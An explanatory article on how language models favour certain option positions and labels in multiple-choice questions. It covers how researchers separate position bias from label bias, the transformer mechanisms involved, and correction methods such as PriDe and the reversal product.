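# How Transformers Come to Favour Certain Option Positions and Labels in Multiple-Choice Questions

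## Position bias, label bias and the parts of a transformer

Large language models often have to pick one item from a short list, such as the right answer to an exam question, the better of two essays, or a reply to a survey question. The order of the items and the letters beside them should not affect the choice, but in many models they do. A model may favour an option because of its place in the list, whatever its content or label (*position bias*), or because of the letter, number or symbol attached to it (*label bias*). Researchers study both biases by rearranging the options and labels and comparing the model's answers, and by tracing the computation that produces them.

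One question with two options is enough to show the effect. Suppose a model has to continue this prompt:

```
Question: Which drink is better on a cold morning?
Options:
(A) tea
(B) coffee
Answer: (
```

The prompt ends with an open bracket, so a letter is the natural continuation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same layout for questions with four options. The model outputs "A". If we swap the drinks, so that coffee is beside (A) and tea is beside (B), and run the prompt again, the model still outputs "A". It has therefore chosen tea the first time and coffee the second. If the meaning of the options had determined the answer, the model would have switched to "B", the new label for tea. The *content-driven choice* is the part of a choice that follows an option's meaning when the order and labels change.

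This result is consistent with either position bias or label bias, because the option marked (A) came first in both prompts. A model that favours the first option would output "A" twice, and so would a model that favours the letter A. An unbiased model picking letters at random would also repeat its letter half the time. Repeating the runs deals with chance, but telling the two biases apart requires a prompt that separates position from label, such as a list in which (B) comes above (A). If an experiment has not varied the two separately, the safe term is *selection bias*, which covers both. A preference for options near the start of a list is called *primacy*, and a preference for options near the end is called *recency*.

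### Test scores and preferences

Two papers released as preprints in 2023 and published in 2024 brought the effect to wide notice. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka showed that reordering the options changed models' scores, and looked for an explanation in the options' positions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and introduced the term "selection bias". They drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects, with each of the four letters as the right answer 250 times. Meta's Llama-30B chose A 34.6 per cent of the time, B 27.3 per cent, C 22.3 per cent and D 15.8 per cent. On the full test, its score rose from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent when the researchers moved every right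 answer to A, and fell to 41.2 per cent when they moved every right answer to D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest when the right answers were at C.

Moving an answer to A also moves it to first place, so these swings measure selection bias without separating label bias from position bias. In further tests, which removed or reshuffled the letters, Zheng and colleagues found that label bias was the main cause in most cases, while position bias was present but irregular. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) suggests that position matters more in long lists. Models favoured early options in lists of up to 160, and on two datasets they still did so when the index labels were reversed. The balance between the two biases evidently varies with the model and the list, so a finding about one setting is weak evidence about another.

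How much this bias harms a test score depends on where the right answers are placed. A model that can solve half of a set of four-option questions and answers "A" to the rest scores 62.5 per cent if the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters. It would get the same score on average by guessing at random on the questions it cannot solve. It scores 100 per cent if every right answer is at A, and 50 per cent if every right answer is at D. An even answer key therefore protects the average score but does not correct the bias in individual answers. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, produced a milder version of the same drop with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent when they put the right answers only in positions that the model seldom chose.

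More recent and larger models mostly show smaller gaps. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right answer at each letter in turn and measured the gap between a model's best and worst MMLU scores. When the models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An instruction to think step by step cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change it for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues call this position bias, but (A) always came first in their lists, so it is selection bias by the definitions above.

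Position and label biases are harder to detect in questions about preferences, which have no answer key. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each between two values with no rule for choosing between them. Every model answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose B in all 40 runs. Averaging over the two orders, the usual correction for order effects, gave each side exactly half the choices, so the model's constant choice of B looked the same as having no preference. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93 per cent of the time.

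Opus had the same majority letter under both orders in 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Some of that could be luck, since 20 tosses of a fair coin for each order would produce matching majorities about 34 per cent of the time, or in about six of the 18 dilemmas. When Won and colleagues ran the model through a different access route with reasoning enabled, the count fell to 4. They claim only that the new answers depended on what the options said, not that they were the model's true values. Even that modest claim means the earlier appearance of neutrality is no evidence about the model's values.

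### From the prompt to the scores of "A" and "B"

As far as their makers have disclosed, the models in all these experiments are transformers that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 in Qwen3-8B. It then uses the vector at the last token, here the final "(", to compute raw scores, called *logits*, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The letter biases described so far all depend on the logits of "A" and "B" at that final bracket.

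Between the first layer and the last, the vector at each token position works as a running total. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream* and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate, since it does no processing of its own. In the notation of Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, a study of the GPT-2 models, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

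$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP.

An *attention head* copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Where it looks and what it copies are separate matters, governed by separate weights. To settle where it looks, the head compares the vector at the current position with the vector at every position open to it, and converts the comparisons into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to 1. A second set of weights determines what passes across. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's addition to position $i$ as

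$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ does the copying.

At the final bracket of the tea-and-coffee prompt, a head might give a weight of 0.7 to the "A" in "(A)" and 0.1 to the "B" in "(B)". If what it copies raises the logit of the letter it attends to, it pushes the output towards "A". This push is a selection bias if the head attends to "A" whatever the list contains, but not if it attends to "A" because the model favours tea and would attend to "B" if the two drinks were swapped. To give the right letter, the model must also link the text "tea" to the label "A", a step that researchers call *symbol binding*. Wong and colleagues stress that a wrong letter may therefore mean a failure to solve the question or a failure to bind the solution to its letter.

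The condition $j \le i$ in the formula is the *causal mask*, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the first version of the prompt, the vector at "tea" cannot contain any information about the coffee, which comes later, but the vector at "coffee" can contain information about the tea. Swapping the drinks reverses this, so it changes what the model can compute about each option as it reads the list. Only the tokens after the list, including the final bracket, can draw on both options in full.

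*Positional encoding* supplies information about how far apart two tokens are, which the comparison inside a head does not register by itself. GPT-2 uses absolute encoding, which adds to each token's starting vector another vector that stands for its position (1, 2, 3 and so on). Llama and Qwen models use relative encoding, which rotates the vectors that a head compares by an angle that grows with position, so that the result reflects the distance between the two tokens.

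The rest of each layer is the MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Even in small language models, an MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the current vector and multiplies a fixed vector of its own, its *MLP value vector*, by that number. The MLP adds up the products and puts the sum into the residual stream. If a neuron's value vector points in a direction that raises the logit of "A", and the neuron becomes active on every multiple-choice prompt regardless of the options, then "A" starts each question with an advantage.

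Since every component adds to the same total, the final scores can be split into contributions. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the end, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" equals the sum of what the starting vector, each head and each MLP contribute to that difference. Suppose that, in the example with the swapped options, the contributions that depend on the drinks favour tea by 0.5, and the rest favour the first option, lettered A, by 1. With tea at (A) the difference is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and with coffee at (A) it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "A" therefore scores higher both times, with a probability of about 82 per cent in the first run and 62 per cent in the second, counting only the two letters. The preference for tea changes the logits but not the chosen letter. Swapping the drinks cannot show how much of the 1 comes from the position and how much from the letter, because the first option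 is lettered A in both runs. In a real model the contributions may not add up so neatly, since later layers react to what earlier layers have written.

### Ways of looking inside

The *logit lens* applies the model's last step to an intermediate vector, as if it were the final one. It can show the layer at which "A" starts to score higher than "B", or which letter a single head or neuron favours. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the option the model has just read is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

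To test whether a model uses a piece of internal information, researchers have to interfere with its computation. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, to see what changes. *Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving a vector while a model processes "The Louvre is in", inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and measuring the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". *Path patching* restricts the effect of the copied vector to chosen routes, such as from an early head to a particular later head.

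In the drinks example, one could copy a head's output from the run with coffee first into the run with tea first and check whether the difference of 1.5 falls towards 0.5. A fall would indicate that the head carries information about which drink is in which position. This test would miss a head that adds the same push towards "A" in both runs, because the copied vector would match the one it replaced. Setting that head's output to zero would reveal its effect.

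## Measuring position preference and label preference separately

In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from research papers, a system chose D on 22 of 50 four-option questions, where an even spread would give 12 or 13. D always came last, so the count fits label bias and position bias equally well. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the right answer through all four letters and found that some models did worse when it was at D. They noted that their test could not separate the two causes either. Neither test used lists with the letters out of order, which could help separate them.

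### Four prompts for two options

Call the options X and Y. X can come first or second, and it can carry the letter A or B, which makes four prompts. The quantity to record for each is the log-odds of choosing X: the logit of X's letter minus the logit of Y's letter at the point where the model has to answer. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values favour X. Suppose a model gives these results:

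| List in the prompt | Place of X | Label of X | Log-odds of X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) X, (B) Y | first | A | 1.4 | 80% |
| (B) X, (A) Y | first | B | 0.8 | 69% |
| (B) Y, (A) X | second | A | 0.0 | 50% |
| (A) Y, (B) X | second | B | −0.6 | 35% |

The simplest account is that three effects add up:

$$\text{log-odds of X} = c \pm p \pm l$$

Here $c$ is the effect of content. We add the position effect $p$ when X comes first and subtract it when X comes second. We add the label effect $l$ when X is labelled A and subtract it when X is labelled B. Averaging all four results cancels $p$ and $l$ and leaves $c = 0.4$. Half the difference between the averages with X first (1.1) and X second (−0.3) gives $p = 0.7$. Likewise, half the difference between the averages with X labelled A (0.7) and X labelled B (0.1) gives $l = 0.3$. This model prefers X, but its preference for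 the first position is stronger.

An ordinary test contains only the top and bottom rows, in which A precedes B. Their average is still 0.4, so the test recovers the content effect. Half their difference is $p + l = 1.0$, but a model with no position bias and a label effect of 1.0, or one with a position effect of 1.5 and a label effect of −0.5, would produce the same two numbers. The two middle rows, in which B precedes A, give the second equation needed to separate $p$ from $l$, because half their difference is $p - l = 0.4$.

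With four results and only three effects to estimate, we can also check whether position and label interact. Here they don't appear to, since changing X's label from A to B lowers the log-odds by 0.6 in both places. If the drop were 0.6 in one place and 2 in the other, they would interact, and no single number could describe either effect. Interaction is a real risk because a list that starts with (B) is unusual and may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to any preference.

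Choices alone show much less. A model that always outputs its top-scoring letter would pick X, X, either option, and Y in the four prompts, which makes the position effect visible but almost hides the label effect. When the biases are extreme, however, even choices are enough. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, counted how many answers changed when they reversed the labels, the order or both. On Winogrande, a two-option test of what a gap in a sentence refers to, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model gave these results:

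| Model | Labels reversed, order kept | Order reversed, each option keeping its label | Options reversed under A-then-B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

The smallest model chose options by position, while the two larger ones mostly chose by letter. All three scored between 43 and 49 per cent, so the content of the options had little effect on their answers. The ordinary test, shown in the right-hand column, gives nearly the same figure for all three.

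### Longer lists and repeated runs

With four options, each option has to appear in every combination of four places and four labels. Sixteen prompts are enough if each of four rotations of the options is paired with each of four rotations of the labels. However, rotation leaves the same option nearly always following the same neighbour. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a bias test for models that take images as well as text, uses the orders 1234, 2413, 4321 and 3142, so that each option appears once in each place and directly follows every other option exactly once. In those four orders each label stays with its place, so the test varies the labels separately, by using numbers or by reversing the letters while the options stay where they are.

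Many commercial models do not reveal their logits. Researchers can then run each prompt repeatedly and fit a statistical model to the choices. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) does this for models that pick a software tool from a list, with

$$\Pr(\text{choose } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

where $x_i$ records which of two versions of a description tool $i$ has, $\beta$ is the effect of that difference, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of standing at place $i$ and not last. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together keeps a popular place from passing for a popular description. With two options, $\gamma_1$ equals the $p$ of the worked example, and a further term for each option's label would supply $l$.

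Repeated runs also show how much an answer varies when nothing in the prompt changes. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked each of 60 reasoning questions in its original form, with new option labels, with the options in a new order, and again in its original form. On the 50 questions with objective answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39 both before and after relabelling, although 11 answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers changed when the original prompt was repeated. In 18 model versions run at temperature zero, a setting meant to suppress randomness, relabelling changed 6.7 more answers per hundred than repetition did, and reordering changed 8.2 more. For ten versions added later, the figures were 11.8 and 16.6. For 13 others, run at their default settings, both were below 1. The groups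 contain different models, so the difference between them isn't reliable evidence about the effect of temperature.

In the same study, Satla and Nagaraj asked models to choose freely among the meaningless labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, listed in changing orders. A version of Cohere's Command model showed a clear label preference, choosing RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared in the list. xAI's Grok 3 showed a clear position preference, choosing whichever label came first in all 50 replies.

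### Rotating, relabelling and removing

Most published tests use a method that needs fewer prompts than the full design. *Cyclic permutation* rotates the options under fixed letters, so that each option's text appears once beside each letter. Four options need four prompts, compared with 24 for all possible orders. This balances out the selection bias but doesn't show whether it comes from position or label.

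This kind of test can also show whether a model uses the content of the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, applied it to questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. He hid the questions, left only the options, and placed the right answer in each slot in turn. If a model ignored what the options said, its accuracy with the right answer in a given slot would equal the rate at which it picked that slot, and the four accuracies would add up to 100 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2 per cent with the right answer first and 65.0 per cent with it last, which shows a large selection bias, but its four accuracies added up to 142.7 per cent, so it was also using the content of the options. Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 108.5 per cent, which is too close to 100 to be evidence that it used the content.

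Zheng and colleagues separated letter from position by shuffling the labels, so that B could mark an option anywhere in the list. For each letter, they took the percentage of questions answered correctly when that letter marked the right answer, then calculated the standard deviation of these percentages, called the standard deviation of recalls. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 with the letters in their usual order and 5.1 with them shuffled. Shuffling should average out any steady preference for a position, so the remaining spread suggests a preference for particular letters. Accuracy also fell from 67.2 to 63.9 per cent, which suggests that the unusual order itself caused some errors.

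When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters altogether, the spread for GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 1.0. Removing the letters also changed how the model answered. It output a single token when the options had letters, but had to write out the chosen option when they did not. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. A fall in bias may therefore come partly from the new way of answering. Removal did not help every model. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias, and the bias of two Llama 2 models on MMLU rose slightly. The researchers suggest that position and label had been biasing the two Llama 2 models in opposite directions.

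Removing labels has the opposite effect when models write questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write four-option questions and mark the right answer. Nine of the ten put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. The share rose from 28.5 to 55.2 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and from 47.9 to 56.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all ten models, the odds of the right answer being first rose by 76 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the exception. Its share stayed near 11 per cent, and without letters it put almost half of its right answers third. Tang and colleagues think that letters help a model spread the right answers across positions. These results do not contradict those for GPT-3.5-turbo, because placing an answer is a different task from choosing one, but they mean that a list without labels cannot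 serve as a neutral baseline for measuring position bias alone.

Another test gives both options identical text, which sets the content effect to zero, so any remaining preference is bias. The labels still have to vary independently of the order, because if the identical options are always marked (A) and then (B), we can again measure only the sum $p + l$. The bias may also be larger in this test than on questions the model can answer, since the content gives the model no reason to prefer either option. The section on causal masking discusses an experiment of this type.

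### PriDe: dividing out a preference for letters

Zheng and colleagues turned cyclic permutation into a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It adjusts the probabilities that come out of a model and leaves the computation inside untouched. Its assumption is that the probability of a letter is the product of a standing preference for that letter and a belief about the option beside it:

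$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(o_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is the letter and $o_j$ the option it marks. The correction has four steps.

1. Take a small part of the test, such as 5 per cent of the questions, and ask each of them under every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has stood beside every letter once, so beliefs about the options add the same amount to each average and drop out. A softmax turns the averages into a prior over the letters.
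3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask every remaining question once, in its ordinary order. Divide each letter's probability by the average prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

In the two ordinary prompts of the worked example, the log-odds of A over B are 1.4 when A marks X and 0.6 when A marks Y. Their average, 1.0, is the prior. Dividing the probabilities by the prior subtracts 1.0 from each log-odds value, leaving 0.4 and −0.4. Both results favour X by 0.4, the true content effect.

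The method requires no answer key and, after the sampling stage, no extra computation per question. Across 20 models, it reduced the bias more than rotation did with the same amount of computation, and a prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others. Most of the answers it changed were ones in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices.

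The "prior for letters" in the example is 1.0, although the label effect is only 0.3. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prior includes position bias, because each letter always has the same position in ordinary lists. This does no harm in those lists. If (B) X came before (A) Y, however, the same correction would subtract 1.0 from A's log-odds of −0.8, giving X a lead of 1.8.

PriDe's assumption that one prior fits all questions can also fail, because position bias can change with the number and length of the answers. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick out their own answer from a list of answers by different models. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no order preference with two answers, but strongly favoured the last with three or five. In the models they examined most closely, longer answers strengthened any existing bias.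 A prior estimated from questions with short answers may therefore be too weak for questions with long ones.

### Labels or positions?

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the shuffling and removal tests that label bias is the main cause. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) had instead proposed that when a model is uncertain between its top options, a position bias decides which one it picks, and the direction of that bias depends on the question. Zheng and colleagues objected that this study never tested the labels.

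Ovcharov varied the labels in an August 2026 study and concluded that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". With the questions hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9.2 per cent of the time under Latin letters, 9.8 per cent under Cyrillic letters and 9.0 per cent under digits. Nova Pro's rates, in the same order, were 18.0, 14.7 and 18.2 per cent. The labels did affect how often Sonnet picked the last slot, which ranged from 31.0 per cent with digits to 47.7 per cent with Cyrillic letters.

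Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues tested systems from 2023, and models do differ, as the Llama 2 results and the contrast between Command and Grok 3 show. But the results conflict even for GPT-3.5-turbo. Wei and colleagues also tested it on MMLU, using a version released a few months after the one that Zheng and colleagues used. Reversing the labels changed 24.2 per cent of its answers, and reversing the order of the options changed 31.0 per cent. Order mattered more than labels in 17 of 18 comparisons across GPT-3.5-turbo and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

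The difference in methods explains more of this. The standard deviation of recalls detects a preference that is consistent across many questions, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out. If order pushes a model towards early options on some questions and late ones on others, many answers change but the recalls stay roughly equal. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed this kind of position bias. GPT-3.5-turbo could well have both a steady preference for certain letters and a larger, inconsistent sensitivity to order.

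The way Ovcharov changed the labels weakens his conclusion. He switched alphabets but kept each set of labels in its usual order, so Latin A, Cyrillic А and the digit 1 all marked the first option. A model that avoids the first symbol of any series would therefore behave just like one that avoids the first position. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with lower-case letters and digits, found no marked fall in the bias, and took this as support for label bias, whereas Ovcharov took the stability of his first-slot rates as evidence against it. The case for label bias in GPT-3.5-turbo is stronger than the case for position bias in Sonnet because it rests on shuffled labels, which can separate the two explanations. Ovcharov also measured the slot rates without the questions, and the rates may not hold when the questions are included.

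### A bias score with two factors

The difference between a steady preference and a changeable answer can be expressed exactly in mathematics. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) starts from a common measure of selection bias, the *pooled standard deviation*. To calculate it, researchers ask every question under every rotation, compute the share of all answers that falls on each letter, and take the standard deviation of those shares.

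A question whose answer stays on one option contributes one answer to each letter, because the option visits each letter once. Such questions produce an even spread $u$, even if the chosen option is wrong. Only questions whose answer changes can make the shares uneven. If these make up a fraction $F$ of the test, the *flip rate*, and $g$ is the distribution of their answers over the letters, then the distribution $f$ of all answers is

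$$f = (1 - F)\,u + F g$$

Subtracting $u$ from both sides gives $f - u = F(g - u)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = F \times \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

Ok and colleagues call $\mathrm{SD}(g)$ the *positional skew*. A model that changes its answer on 80 per cent of questions with a skew of 0.05 has a pooled standard deviation of 0.04, as does a model that changes its answer on 20 per cent with a skew of 0.20. Despite its name, the skew includes label bias, because rotation keeps the letters in their usual places.

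In tests of 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Models flipped most often when their top two options had similar probabilities, which fits the part of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's proposal about uncertainty. Questions about images may follow the same pattern. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), reversing the list changed 30 to 45 per cent of answers on MMMU, a set of college-level problems, but as few as 3.5 per cent elsewhere. The skew followed the letter preferences that PriDe estimates.

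Ok and colleagues then compared PriDe with a method from Wei and colleagues, the *reversal product*. It asks a question in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies the two probabilities that each option received, and picks the option with the largest product. For tests with more than two options, the average results were:

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Model pairs that change rank with order | Accuracy | Questions always answered with the same wrong option |
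|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

The changes in flip rate and skew are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to percentages. PriDe and the reversal product had similar results on the accuracy gap, but PriDe mostly changed which letters the unstable answers fell on, while the reversal product made answers more stable. Much of that added stability did not improve accuracy, since the share of questions on which the model kept choosing the same wrong option rose by more than accuracy did.

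The reversal product also fails to remove some preferences. In a four-option list, reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones remains. When Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of both kinds to the models' scores, the reversal product removed the steady decline but kept the preference for outer letters, while PriDe largely removed both.

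### When averaging over orders hides the content

Another common remedy is to run a question in both orders and count how often the model picks each option overall. This fails when position outweighs content. Davidson and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which each option receives a random score centred on its quality, $\mu_A$ or $\mu_B$, the option in the favoured place gets a bonus $\beta$, and the higher score wins. If A is in the favoured place, it wins with probability

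$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B + \beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other place, $\beta$ counts against A. When $\beta$ is much larger than the difference in quality, A wins almost always in one order and almost never in the other, and the average is close to one half whichever option is better.

The same happens in the worked example. With no bias, a content effect of 0.4 in log-odds would make the model choose X 59.9 per cent of the time. With the combined bias of 1.0, the average over the two ordinary prompts is only slightly lower, at 57.8 per cent. With a bias of 5, the model chooses X in 99.6 per cent of runs in one order and 1.0 per cent in the other, an average of 50.3 per cent. It would take nearly 4,000 runs for the excess over 50 per cent to reach twice its standard error. If the model always outputs its top-scoring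 letter, the average is exactly 50 per cent whenever the bias exceeds 0.4, and more runs cannot reveal the content effect. Claude Opus 4.8 could therefore appear neutral on a dilemma while choosing B every time.

Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem. With a bias of 5, the log-odds from the two prompts are 5.4 and −4.6, and their mean recovers the content preference of 0.4. This calculation assumes that content and bias add, which is worth checking when the bias is so large. It also requires access to the model's scores. Sampled choices are a poor substitute here because 20 identical answers out of 20 give no finite estimate of the log-odds.

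When only a model's choices are available, those that go against its bias are the most informative. Claude 3 Opus usually favoured the last answer in the self-recognition test, but it was right more often when it picked the first. In Davidson and colleagues' model, this would happen because an option in the unfavoured position tends to win only when its lead in quality is large enough to overcome $\beta$.

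## Which positions models favour, and under what conditions

The position effect $p$ had a fixed size and sign in the worked example, but in real models both can change with the options, the length of the list and the wording of the prompt. A proposed mechanism for position bias must also explain these changes.

### First, last or middle

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models which colour is best for a child's room and which job applicant is stronger. The researchers sorted the colours and CVs into four tiers of quality and compared options only within a tier, in every order. The colour prompt named the colours in a sentence, without letters or numbers, so label bias cannot explain the colour results. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first of two options at temperature 1, where a model samples answers in proportion to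 the probabilities it assigns them. Without position bias, every figure would be close to 50, even if the model preferred one of the colours.

| Choice | Model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours | Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours | Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
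| CVs | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| CVs | Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| CVs | Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

Every row starts with primacy and ends with recency, but the models switch at different tiers. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model that took only the colour test, follows the same pattern. A mechanism that always favours the first option cannot produce these results, because the sign of $p$ depends on how good the options are.

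Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard learned in training, and exaggerates the merits of options above it and the faults of options below it. They concede that this explanation does not account for the results with three options. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle of three off-white colours 83 per cent of the time, and the middle CV 82 to 92 per cent of the time in the three lower tiers. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour in its worst tier 69 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle. In its second tier of colours, for example, it chose the first 40 per cent of the time, the middle 10 per cent and the last 49 per cent.

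Llama's pattern resembles the curve for human memory. In *The Interference Gap* (2026), people recalled 78 per cent of items in the first position, 52 per cent in the tenth and 85 per cent in the twentieth. The similarity does not show a shared cause, because people have to remember the list, while a transformer can still attend to it when it answers. *GYROval* (2026) notes that people taking surveys tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A model that receives only text has no equivalent of that difference.

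The percentages in the table are weak evidence of how often position decides a choice in practice, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs in which neither option won consistently, and each model saw only one pair of colours per tier.

### Ties and fragile preferences

If a model has no preference between two colours, it does no harm by choosing the first. The order matters more if it overrides a preference. To tell these cases apart, Yin and colleagues presented each pair equally often in both orders and compared the choices at temperature 0, where the model nearly always gives its top-scoring answer, with the choices at temperature 1.

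| Class | Choices at temperature 0 | Choices at temperature 1, over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for *a* | *a* in both orders | *a* more than half the time |
| Fragile preference for *a* | the order decides, so *a* half the time | *a* more than half the time |
| Indifference | the order decides, so *a* half the time | *a* exactly half the time |

Their illustration uses two options worth 5 and 5.1 to a model, with a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. With no randomness, the first option always wins. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's score, the better option wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second. It therefore wins 62.5 per cent of the time over both orders, which reveals the model's preference for it.

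At temperature 0, position decided at least 98 per cent of the choices in all twelve combinations of model and colour tier. After 600 runs of each pair at temperature 1, the models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve combinations, and for one CV in five of twelve pairs of CVs. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy in 65 per cent of runs at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it chose whichever colour came second, even when that was burgundy.

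Indifference is harder to establish, because no number of runs can prove that a model chooses each option exactly half the time. Strong position bias can also hide a preference, even over repeated runs. In the lowest tier, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second CV in practically every comparison, even at temperature 1, so each CV received half the choices whether or not the model preferred one.

### Why uncertainty magnifies a fixed effect

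Order usually matters most when the options are close. The position effect does not have to grow for this to happen. Suppose that it stays at $p = 1$ in log-odds while the content effect $c$ varies:

| Content effect $c$ | Chance of choosing X when first | Chance of choosing X when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 points |
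| 6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 points |

The softmax causes this because a small change in log-odds changes a probability $P$ by about $P(1-P)$ times as much, a factor of 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when $P$ is 99 per cent. If the model always gives its top-scoring answer, order changes the answer only when $c$ lies between $-p$ and $p$.

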